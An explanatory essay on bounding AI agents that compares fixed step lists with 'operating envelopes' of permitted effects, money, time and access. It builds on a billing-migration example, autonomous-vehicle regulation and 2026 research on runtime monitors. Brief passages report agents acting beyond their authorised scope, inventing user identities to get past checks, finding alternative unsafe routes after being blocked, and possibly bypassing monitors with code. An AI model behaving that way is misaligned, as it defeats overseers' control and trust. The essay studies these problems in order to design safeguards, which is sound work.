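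This arrangement is useful because the fire chief knows where the hoses will go, which no car could infer from its cameras, and the company knows where its cars are. But a car stuck in floodwater or waiting for a remote assistant cannot follow the direction to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines the company's duty as issuing the direction, after commenters objected that an earlier draft went further than the statute. The department can still restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars stay in a closed area.

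The 2026 rules also require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Dispatchers spent far longer than that on hold with Waymo during San Francisco's power cut.

### How far can a company judge itself?

The case for letting the operator enforce its own bounds is that it has more data and can act faster. Waymo can inspect the sensor recordings from every car, and its committee met the day after the incidents of 19 April and 18 May. The department receives much less data. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company submits a description of how its evidence supports its safety case, because the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous". Companies then send operational data monthly or quarterly, though the department can also ask about particular incidents. A regulator that relied on quarterly reports could have missed the whole period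 from 1 October to 11 November.

Outsiders can also be too cautious. A regulator is likely to get the blame if a robotaxi kills a road worker, but not if a ban sends passengers into human-driven cars that crash more often. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that the company's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

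Crash statistics would have missed the freeway problem. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane incidents this autumn. The people most at risk were road workers standing behind cones, and a car that passes them at speed without hitting anyone counts as a safe trip. An operator that judges itself by crashes can therefore sincerely believe it is doing well.

Waymo was quick to stop its cars but poor at judging whether it had fixed them. It restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, resuming each time, and the narrower limits it set on 6 November failed within three days. Its record with school buses is similar. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*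 (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

An honest company can make this mistake. Engineers who have found a plausible cause and written a repair naturally expect it to work, and every week of testing delays the return of a service that customers want. The evidence also accumulates slowly. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every five days. By the rule of three, the company would need about 139 days of driving on the same scale without an incident to show with 95% confidence that a new repair had cut this rate to a tenth. Waymo's pause in the spring lasted 37 days, if the date in its filing is right.

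The department cannot wait for 139 clean days of driverless driving either, because its own order forbids that driving. It could accept tests with people at the wheel, then let a few driverless cars back onto freeways and widen the permission in steps. It could also seek evidence that doesn't come from Waymo. The agencies that close lanes have records of where and when they did so, and comparing those records with the cars' positions would reveal most incursions without relying on the cars to detect them.

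Independent records matter because a regulator that depends on the company's account can be misled. After a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. An outside enforcer with no data of its own would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

The operator should therefore keep the power to stop its vehicles at any moment, since no other organisation can act as quickly. Where a simple backup exists, a monitor in the vehicle should act even sooner. But once a company's repair has failed, someone else should decide whether the next one is good enough, using at least some evidence that the company did not produce. In 2026, AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute reported AI agents acting outside their authorised scope. An agent's own statement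 that it stayed within its bounds is likewise weak evidence unless someone can check it against a record the agent could not alter.

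## What would an operating envelope for an AI agent contain?

A record of an AI agent's actions can show a breach only if somebody has stated the agent's bounds in advance. For an agent that works in software, those bounds cover what it may change and what it may use up.

Suppose a company is replacing its billing system and wants an agent to copy 1,200 customer records into the new one. A manager approves this plan:

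1. Count the records in the old system and confirm that there are 1,200.
2. Confirm that the new table is empty.
3. Copy ten records as a trial.
4. Compare the ten copies with the originals.
5. Copy the next batch of up to 100 records.
6. Compare these copies with the originals and correct any faulty ones.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until all 1,200 records are in the new table.
8. Send the manager a report.

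An effect-and-resource envelope would let the agent choose the order of these steps, but whoever writes the envelope must first decide what counts as an effect.

### Effects and baselines

An effect is a change relative to a stated baseline. The baseline can be the contents of both systems when the agent starts, or what those contents would have been when the effect is measured if the agent had never run.

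For any item *i*, such as a customer's address, let *s*₀(*i*) be its value at the start, *s*(*i*) its value at the end, and *n*(*i*) the value it would have had at the end without the agent. The effects are all the items for which *s*(*i*) ≠ *s*₀(*i*) when measured from the starting state, or *s*(*i*) ≠ *n*(*i*) when measured against the no-agent baseline.

The two baselines can lead to different verdicts if anything else happens during the run. The envelope in this table forbids any effect on the old billing system.

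| Event during the run | Compared with the starting state | Compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen customers change their own addresses | Breach: 15 changes | No effect |
| The agent slows the old system so much that the 10 o'clock invoices don't go out | No effect | Breach: missing invoices |
| The agent overwrites three balances | Breach: 3 changes | Breach: 3 changes |

The no-agent baseline gives the more sensible result in the first two rows, but nobody can observe it. A practical substitute is a database log that records which account made each change. It would show that customers changed the 15 addresses and the agent changed the three balances, but it would not show invoices that never went out. To catch those, the company would need a list of the jobs due that morning and a check that each one ran.

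Comparing only the final states can also miss a breach. If the agent makes the customer table public for five minutes and then private again, the table ends up as it began, but a stranger may have copied it.

These ideas come from research on impact measures, penalties meant to stop an AI system from causing side effects while it pursues a goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues warned that penalising every departure from the starting state would make an agent resist changes that have nothing to do with it. The billing agent, for example, would have reason to stop customers from changing their addresses. They suggested comparing the outcome instead with what would happen if the agent stayed passive.

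Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2018 that this baseline can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose an agent's job is to stop a duplicate charge. Without the agent, the customer would have paid twice, so a penalty for departing from that outcome gives the agent a reason to put the charge through after stopping it. Krakovna and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has stopped the charge, doing nothing leaves it stopped, so the agent gains nothing by putting it through. They tested the idea in small simulated worlds. Turner and colleagues later proposed penalising changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

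An impact measure is meant to capture side effects that nobody has listed. The agent envelopes that researchers and officials proposed in 2026 are less ambitious, since they mostly list permitted actions and specific limits. Such limits are easier to check, but they cover only what their writers thought of.

### The billing envelope

| Field | Limit for this job |
|---|---|
| Objects the agent may read | The 1,200 customer records and the new table |
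| Objects it may change | The new table only |
| Permitted operations | Adding rows and correcting its own rows; no deletions and no messages to customers |
| Size of changes | At most 1,200 new rows; at most 3 GB exported from the old system |
| Reversibility | A person must be able to undo everything by emptying the new table |
| Money | Warning at $30, stop at $40 |
| Time | Two hours from the first read |
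| Computation | One running copy of the agent, reading at most five records a second |
| Credentials | A temporary account that expires after two hours |
| Network reach | The two billing systems and the agent's own platform |
| Errors | At most 100 unchecked copies at a time; the sixth faulty record stops the run |
| Conditions for starting | The approved version of the agent, an empty table that nobody uses yet, and automatic customer messages switched off |
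| Response at a limit | At $30, the platform alerts the manager and the agent carries on. The platform blocks and logs forbidden actions. At any other limit, the agent stops, leaves both tables as they are and reports |

A list of permitted operations doesn't fully control an agent's effects. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a record could still blank out every field in it, so the old system has to be closed to all changes. The new system might also send a welcome e-mail whenever someone adds a customer, in which case 1,200 customers would receive one without the agent sending any messages itself. Switching off automatic messages before the run prevents this.

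The writer must also decide whether temporary files count, because the table, read literally, would forbid the agent from saving a batch to a file before loading it.

If each of the 1,200 records comes with 2 MB of old invoices, the whole set is 2.4 GB, so the 3 GB limit leaves room to copy 300 records again. If the transfer failed halfway and the agent started from the beginning, it would need 3.6 GB in total, so it has to resume where it stopped. The limit on network reach, not the size limit, stops the agent from sending the records to a stranger, because all 1,200 fit within 3 GB.

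Computation needs its own limit, even though the company pays for it out of the $40, because an agent could spend little and still read the old system so fast that the invoices fail. A limit of five records a second hardly slows the job, since reading all 1,200 takes four minutes.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends credentials that cover only the task, expire, and that the agent cannot pass to another agent. As a rule of thumb, a person should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. The temporary account also enforces the time limit, since it stops working after two hours whatever the agent does.

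Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as the operation. IMDA contrasts rescheduling a meeting, which is easy to reverse, with sending an e-mail to someone outside the company. In the billing job, nobody uses the new table yet, so a person can empty it without harm and the agent can stop safely at any point. If the new system were already sending bills, stopping halfway might leave 600 customers with a bill from each system, and the envelope would need a different fallback.

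### Warnings, stops and faulty records

The cost limit has a warning tier to give people time to respond, which is also why process plants set several limits on one temperature. Suppose the company expects to pay 2 cents a record, or $24 for all 1,200. The warning comes at $30 and should include the number of records copied. If the agent has copied 900, it has spent about 3.3 cents on each, and at that rate the full copy will cost $40. If it has copied only 750, it has spent 4 cents on each and would need $48 to finish. The manager can then raise the limit or accept a partial copy. The agent must not be able to raise the limit itself.

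The $40 limit also needs a margin. If a batch can cost up to $2, the platform has to refuse a new batch once spending passes $38.

Six faulty records are 0.5% of the total. The count should include copies that the agent later corrects, because otherwise the agent could make and correct hundreds of mistakes without reaching the limit. If 1% of copies are faulty, the sixth fault appears after about 600 records on average. A bad conversion rule that spoils every name would reach the limit after six comparisons. Without the limit of 100 unchecked copies, the agent could leave all the comparisons until the end, when it would already have made 1,200 bad copies.

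The definition of "faulty" also needs a baseline. The agent should compare each copy with the original as it was at the moment of copying. If six customers changed their addresses after the agent copied their records, a comparison with the current originals would find six differences and stop the run, even though the agent had made no mistakes.

### Proposals from 2026

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five components. Its main example is an agent that looks for money laundering.

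| Component | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary | Actions the agent may take | Flag a transaction, file two kinds of report, escalate; no approving loans or making trades |
| Domain scope | Subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
| Safety properties | Conditions that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious activity report on them |
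| Governance constraints | Regulations that apply | US financial rules |
| Autonomy level | How independently it may act | Acts alone within bounds, escalates when uncertain |

A run complies if, at every step, the action is permitted, the subject is in scope, and all the safety properties and regulations hold. This test doesn't include the autonomy level, so an agent that needs approval for every action could act without it and still pass, unless somebody had also written that requirement as a rule. No component is specifically for money, time or computation. A writer could add the $40 limit as a safety property, but the state checked at each step would have to include the running total of spending.

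Tuan and Sanyal tested how well a language model could write test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. The model wrote 1,800 scenarios under four conditions, covering financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the US, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. They measured coverage against a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. They did not test whether such an envelope keeps a working agent within bounds.

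Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented types of user. A plain prompt reached about 41%, and a prompt with text extracts from the ontology reached about 45%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the full ontology. The ontology didn't help the scenarios detect more of the 25 faults the researchers had planted. Even the best method missed more than half of the requirements, although the framework requires 95% coverage to certify an agent. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and judged these scenarios, which could bias the scores. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform behind the framework.

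The second proposal gives language-model agents their own operational design domain (ODD). Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes the world. The second checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD. The third monitors the action itself, for instance a robot's speed and force. The architecture is "assume-guarantee" because each layer guarantees what the next one assumes.

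Their ODD covers physical conditions, what the sensors can detect, and context such as the time of day. It also includes who has authority over an area and social norms such as privacy, which a road vehicle's ODD normally leaves out. Within the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of independence, its permitted actions and tools, and how long it may run before a checkpoint.

They illustrate this with a care robot told to visit three rooms. A medical procedure is under way in one room, so the second layer blocks that visit. The corridor to another is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. If the layers set different numerical limits, the lowest applies. By the same rule, a company-wide $35 limit would override the billing agent's $40 limit.

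If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them work is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. For 99%, 98% and 97%, that is 94%. The formula holds even if the failures are related, but it requires estimates of the three probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues explain that standard statistical methods don't apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. Layers that share a language model may also fail together. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their formulas as a target for certification, and they sketch the architecture without testing it on a real agent.

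For military command, Richard and colleagues recommend checking properties of the envelope, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to prove that an agent will meet it. In the billing job, nobody can prove that an agent will "copy the records carefully", but a program can block every attempt to write outside the new table. The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not test an agent, and they say that even claims limited to a bounded mission envelope will need more mature testing methods.

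They also want test evidence to expire. An agent that keeps its memory between jobs may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it, so the billing company should start each run with the memory the agent had in testing.

IMDA's framework is guidance for organisations, revised in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends limits on an agent's tools and systems, its autonomy, and the area it can affect if it malfunctions. It also recommends access controls over written instructions, because an agent may ignore a prompt but cannot use a tool that the system blocks. A person should approve irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the default should be to refuse it.

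One of its case studies is close to the billing example. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against the credential, blocks anything out of scope and logs it. The agent never receives the salaries or bank details. In its account, Terminal 3 doesn't say how often the hardware blocked an action or whether it ever blocked a correct one.

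Dayos, a business software company, sorts IT requests into three tiers by how serious a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how well the boundaries between the tiers work.

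### Does software have anything like roads and weather?

Someone writing an ODD for a bus can start from ISO's taxonomy of roads, weather and traffic, but software has no comparable taxonomy. One company may keep customer records in a database table while another keeps them in e-mails, and a supplier can add a new function overnight. A critic could therefore reasonably doubt that anyone can list an agent's operating conditions in advance.

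Database permissions supply part of the missing structure. Databases can already allow or refuse reading, adding, changing and deleting separately for each table. The billing envelope's limits on reading and writing translate almost directly into these settings.

An operating envelope would also cover the agent's interfaces. If an agent can act only through a fixed set of tools, each with a strict input format, the envelope's writer can set limits for each tool. This works much less well for agents that use a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. According to IMDA, they can take any action that a person could take with a computer and browser. The same click might open a record or delete it, depending on where the pointer is. For these agents, the limits have to come mainly from the permissions of the account they use.

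Ontologies can add what the data mean and which rules apply. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) starts with a human expert's description of a field. A language model then lists what each process in the field needs to read and write, groups processes with similar needs, and gives each group only the access it requires. In the billing job, copying has to write to the new table, but comparing only has to read both tables, so the company could give the comparison to a second agent that cannot change either table.

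Sterling also derives rules that must hold for the whole system. For example, two agents might share a budget of $100,000 without being able to see each other's spending. If one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. In his design, the agents only propose changes, and a central component checks each proposal against the shared rules before making the change. He proves mathematically that the system preserves these rules, and supplies working code for healthcare billing and for disclosing security flaws.

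The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. Sterling acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly written rule as faithfully as a good one. Tuan and Sanyal similarly note that a regulation missing from the ontology is also missing from the tests. Their results give little reason to think the formal structure solves this problem. In Vietnamese banking, scenarios based on plain text extracts covered 57% of the requirements, while those based on the structured ontology covered only 49%.

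Permissions, interfaces and ontologies are therefore a good starting point for listing what to limit, but they can leave out indirect effects. For example, the welcome e-mail may not appear in the description of the function that adds a row to the new billing table. The writer would probably have to learn about it from the people who run the system.

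## Do envelopes define deviation better than step lists?

A step list and an envelope can classify the same run of the billing job differently, and sometimes both are wrong, as six invented runs show. For this comparison, the envelope is unchanged, but the manager's list also names the export tool for copying records and begins with a backup of the whole new billing system. The backup is useful even though the new table is empty, because adding a row may change other tables too.

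| Run | What goes wrong | Step list | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent checks that the new table is empty before it counts the old records | Nothing | Deviation: false alarm | No deviation |
| 2. The named export tool fails, so the agent uses another | Nothing | Deviation: false alarm | No deviation |
| 3. The agent follows every step while the source data change | 60 customers pay twice | No deviation: misses the harm | Deviation |
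| 4. The agent writes valid but wrong values | Four due dates are wrong | No deviation: misses the harm | No deviation: misses the harm |
| 5. The agent makes 80 small retries | Spending heads for $44 | No deviation: misses the harm | Deviation |
| 6. The agent skips the backup | Nobody can restore the new system | Deviation | No deviation: misses the harm |

The manager would have accepted the first two runs. If the second export tool had sent the records through its maker's servers, it would have broken the envelope's limit on network reach. Under the step list, any substitute tool counts as a deviation, whether or not it is safe.

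In the third run, the agent reads a batch at 9:59 that includes 60 unpaid invoices. At 10:00 the old system collects those payments. A minute later the agent writes the batch to the new table, and the new system automatically charges the same customers again. The log shows every step in the right order. The envelope lets the agent change only the new table, so the second charges are a deviation. But a platform that checks only the agent's own commands would let the batch through, and the company would learn of the charges afterwards from its payment records.

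Both definitions miss the wrong due dates. Four records have dates typed in American order, and the agent reads 04/03 as 4 March instead of 3 April. It makes the same mistake when it compares the copies with the originals, so it finds no faults. The envelope allows up to five faulty records. If the agent had misread 400 dates, the run would have broken the envelope, but the agent's own comparison would still have found no errors.

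In the fifth run, a poor connection makes 80 requests fail at 25 cents each, which adds $20 to the expected $24. Under the step list, the agent must repeat the copying until it finishes, with no limit on attempts. The envelope stops the agent before it spends $40. In the last run, only the step list mentions the backup.

The envelope gives the right verdict in four runs and the step list in one, but these counts depend on which runs are chosen. The list would do better on a job with several safeguards like the backup.

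### What a monitor can enforce

Some of these results follow from work on computer programs that began in the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties people need to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do, which is also a fair description of an envelope.

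*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property *P* as a set of runs. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in *P*.

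"Never write to the old system" is a safety property, because once the agent has written there, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Eventually copy all 1,200 records" is a liveness property, because an agent that has copied none may still copy them all. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The step list combines the safety property "take no step out of order" with the liveness property "reach the last step".

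In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider then asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the run so far and can intervene only by halting the agent. Suppose the rule is "eventually copy all 1,200 records" and the agent has copied 600. If the monitor halts the agent, the job fails, and if it waits, the agent may never finish. The monitor can't decide correctly without knowing the future. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not even all of those.

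An envelope can therefore stop an agent from writing to the old system, but it can't make the agent finish the job. An agent that does nothing never leaves its envelope. A monitor that enforces a step list has the same limitation, since it can block a wrong fifth step but can't make the agent take the right one. Under either definition, somebody has to check separately that the work is complete.

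Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. "Copy all the records within two hours" is a safety property because a run that misses the deadline can't later meet it. But Basin, Jugé and colleagues point out in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) that a monitor can prevent some events and only observe others, such as the passing of time. It can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure by blocking the login, but not a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because there is no action left to block when the time runs out.

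The second charges in the third run are also events that a monitor of the agent can observe but not prevent. To prevent them, the monitor has to act earlier, on something it controls. For example, it could refuse to write any row whose original has changed since the agent read it.

A monitor that can add or suppress actions can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. In the billing job, a monitor could make the backup itself when the agent first tried to write without one. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that it lets only compliant runs through, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't alter the meaning of compliant runs. A monitor could meet both requirements for the step list and still stop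 the first two runs, because the requirements concern the rule as written, not what the manager wanted from it.

### Giving the envelope a memory

A bound on the present state can't express the rule "back up before writing". Suppose the state records only whether a backup exists and how many rows the table holds. An agent that backs up and then writes ten rows reaches the same state as one that writes ten rows and then backs up, although the second agent's backup can't restore the original data. Any test on that state must pass both runs or fail both.

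The solution is to add the relevant history to the state. Let *b* be 0 at the start and 1 once the agent has completed the backup. The envelope then permits a write only if *b* = 1, and the sixth run becomes a deviation. A running total works the same way, and the billing job's $40 limit already depends on one. If *c* is the amount spent so far and the next action costs *a*, the envelope permits the action only if *c* + *a* ≤ 40. By contrast, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 587 had a speed limit that did not account for the previous rudder movement.

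*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies this idea to company policies. Ordinary access control depends on who is acting and what type of action they propose, but not on what they have already done. An agent with permission to read a database and send e-mail can therefore leak the data, even though each action may be harmless by itself. In the paper's framework, a policy takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and facts shared across all the company's agents, and returns the probability of a violation. One example policy requires a check for personal data before an agent uses such data. Another requires a person's approval before a high-risk agent takes any action outside the company.

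A path can have thousands of steps, but the monitor can enforce most of Kaptein and colleagues' policies using only a short record for each task, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved the action, and the number of steps so far. Rules that separate two departments also need a record shared between agents. The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that an agent able to write code might bypass the monitor.

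The memory may have to include uncertainty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that calculates the state an action would lead to and blocks the action if that state breaks a rule. In the paper's example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance of confidential content at 45% for one message and 25% for the other. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold lets both through. But the chance that at least one contains confidential content is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

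Their method calculates an upper limit on the overall risk without assuming independence. They report that it balances security and usefulness better than earlier methods on standard tests. But the limit can exceed the true risk, which leads to needless blocks.

An envelope can enforce the order of a step list if it stores the number of the next step, *k*, and permits only step *k*. Step lists can reproduce an envelope only in principle, because even a modest envelope permits an enormous number of lists. After the ten trial records, for example, the billing agent can copy the remaining 12 batches in about 479 million orders. The two definitions therefore partly overlap, and the practical decision is how much of the history to fix. A step list still needs bounds on money and side effects, and neither definition can ensure that the agent finishes.

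### What experiments on agents have found

The most useful experiment would run the same agents on the same tasks, once under a step list and once under an envelope, and compare completed tasks, violations and false blocks. No such comparison seems to have been published. The 2026 experiments mostly test permission and policy checks, which resemble parts of an envelope.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on each tool call and tests them on τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. On the airline tasks, the checks raised the success rate. An agent that cancels an ineligible booking fails the task, but if a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can try something else. The agents also became more consistent. The rate at which all five attempts at a task succeeded was 0.51 times the single-attempt rate without the checks and 0.67 times with them.

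*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking a forbidden write can save a task that would otherwise fail, but only if the monitor can determine from the recorded state whether the write breaks a rule, the tool itself would allow the write, and the tasks lead agents to break that rule. For example, an extra check adds nothing if the airline's own software already refuses ineligible cancellations.

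The same approach can block a lot of legitimate work elsewhere. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read, the checks in *NOMOS* cut the completion of legitimate work by up to 76 percentage points. The loss came where legitimate work has the same structure as an attack. For example, an agent that pays any invoice in its inbox as written does the same thing whether a supplier or a thief wrote it, so no limit on the type of action can separate the two cases.

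*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards on AgentDojo tasks, one based on an editable tree of policies and the other on a language model that judges each action. Neither guard let through a violation that the test covered. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the policy tree and 57 with the language model. Review took 1.3 seconds per normal task with the policy tree and 4.8 seconds with the language model. The policy tree refused 25 actions in normal tasks and the language model refused three, but nobody had labelled each action as right or wrong, so some refusals may have been correct.

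False blocks are hard to count even with an answer key, because the key itself can be wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a check based on the task's current state that let through no violations in 200 runs and blocked none of 49 correct writes. On an older version of the tasks, it blocked one of 55, but that write cancelled a booking that the airline's rules didn't allow anyone to cancel. The official solution had included it by mistake, and a later edition of the benchmark corrected this.

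Restrictions can also raise costs without preventing much work. In *Permission Denied* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 82 coding tasks known to be solvable under strict permissions derived from US government security guidance. It completed 82.5% in the control condition and 79.3% under the strict permissions, a gap close in size to the variation in the results. The cost rose 24%, from $41.65 to $51.67. Most tasks rarely ran into the restrictions, and a few accounted for most of the blocked actions.

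Writing the rules in the agent's instructions is easier but much less effective. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested 300 risky cases in which the agents lacked facts they needed to apply company policy. The agents broke the policy in 286 cases when their instructions left out the rules and in 122 when the rules were included. A monitor that had those facts could block the action directly.

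An agent blocked from one action may try another way to get the same result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that invented user identities to get past a check, or found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first. This is a good reason to bound the effect, since a rule against writing to the old system covers every way of doing so, provided that the monitor does too.

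There is less evidence about the order of steps. Bensalem and colleagues cite Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of actions while the language model generates them. It followed those rules perfectly on retail and airline tasks. This shows that software can enforce some ordering, but not that a full step list works better than a few such rules. The retail tasks in *NOMOS* include a case where the sequence of steps matters. The shop permits only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer change the address. The checks only made the refusal explicit. A list that put the address change first would presumably have avoided the refusal.

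### When a list is the better choice

A step list is easy to audit. The full billing list, with the backup and every batch written out, has 30 entries, and an auditor can compare it with the log line by line. To audit an envelope, the auditor needs a record of everything the agent changed, including unexpected changes. A good log makes this easier. In Sterling's design, the central component records each refused change with the rule it would have broken, and each accepted change with proof that the rules still hold.

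People also know more about what a fixed procedure does. If the company ran the same 30 steps on a test copy last week, it has probably discovered the automatic charges. An envelope permits sequences that nobody has tried. This difference matters most when a step's effect depends on the steps before it, as with the backup and the shop's single modification. If almost every step in a procedure is like this, the list may be the shortest accurate description of what is safe.

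But the longer a step list is, the more likely a run is to depart from it harmlessly. Suppose each of the 30 steps has a 2% chance of needing some harmless change, such as a different tool or an extra check. The chance that a run needs no change is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of runs would stop for approval unnecessarily. A manager who approves harmless changes every day will probably start approving them without reading them. Kaptein and colleagues raise a similar concern about reviewers who face a lot of context under time pressure.

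An envelope lets the agent deal with those changes itself. It also remains useful when conditions differ from what the manager expected. A spending limit, for example, applies whether the connection is good or bad. That is a strong reason to prefer an envelope for work that varies from run to run.

### Side effects that nobody listed

One objection to envelopes is that they cover only the side effects their writers thought of. The usual reply is a restrictive default, which forbids whatever the envelope doesn't expressly permit. This default works well for the billing agent's own writes, because the agent's account can change only the new table.

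The reply is much weaker for indirect effects. A default ban forbids the second charges in the third run, but the monitor has no forbidden command to block, because the agent only adds a permitted row. Making the ban stricter doesn't solve this. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one but may also forbid harmless runs, and the strictest possible rule forbids every run. Banning all new rows, for example, would leave the company without a billing system.

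The objection also applies to the step list, since "copy the next batch" doesn't mention charging anyone. A rehearsal would reveal the charges. The company can run two identical copies of both systems, use the agent on only one pair, and compare every table and outgoing message afterwards. The other pair shows what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can observe during the real job. A rehearsal can still miss effects that depend on live conditions, such as a payment that arrives halfway through a batch.

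### An envelope with a few fixed steps

The manager can use both definitions in the same job. An envelope can cover most of the work, with a few mandatory steps where order matters and checkpoints where a person must approve actions before they have irreversible effects.

| Element | In the billing job | When it is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Limits on tables, money, time and network reach, with everything else forbidden | The work varies, and software can check each limit before the agent acts |
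| Mandatory step | A completed backup before the first write | Later work depends on the step, and the agent could finish without it |
| Checkpoint | The manager's approval before the new system may charge customers | The effect is irreversible, and a person has enough information to judge it |
| Full step list | Not needed | Order matters almost everywhere, and conditions rarely change |

The last element of Bensalem and colleagues' "autonomy envelope" limits how long an agent may run before a checkpoint, which suits work in which small errors build up. The billing job instead needs a checkpoint at a particular effect, the start of charging. Suppose a review takes ten minutes of the manager's time, worth $10, and has a 1% chance of catching a serious error. If wrong charges would cost the company $5,000, a review just before charging begins saves $50 on average. Before that point, the company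 can empty the table and repeat the job for about $24, so a $10 review after each batch would save only 24 cents on average.

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) offers a similar test for deciding which rules software should enforce while an agent works. A rule qualifies if the facts it depends on are available before the action, the rule is clear, and a mistake would be hard to correct later. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, software checks that each supplier is on an approved list, and a person approves purchases above €5,000. Koch leaves the question of whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly to audits and human review, because it is too open for an automatic check. Koch has not yet tested the proposed method in a working company.

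The combined form would accept the swapped steps and the substitute export tool, stop the retries, and require the backup. It would also prevent the double charges if the new system can't charge anyone until the manager approves, and if the company updates any records that changed after the agent copied them.

The four wrong due dates could still get through. If the manager inspected 30 of the 1,200 records at random before approving, the chance of seeing any of the four would be about 10%. A separate program with its own rule for reading dates could compare all 1,200, and the manager could require that step too.
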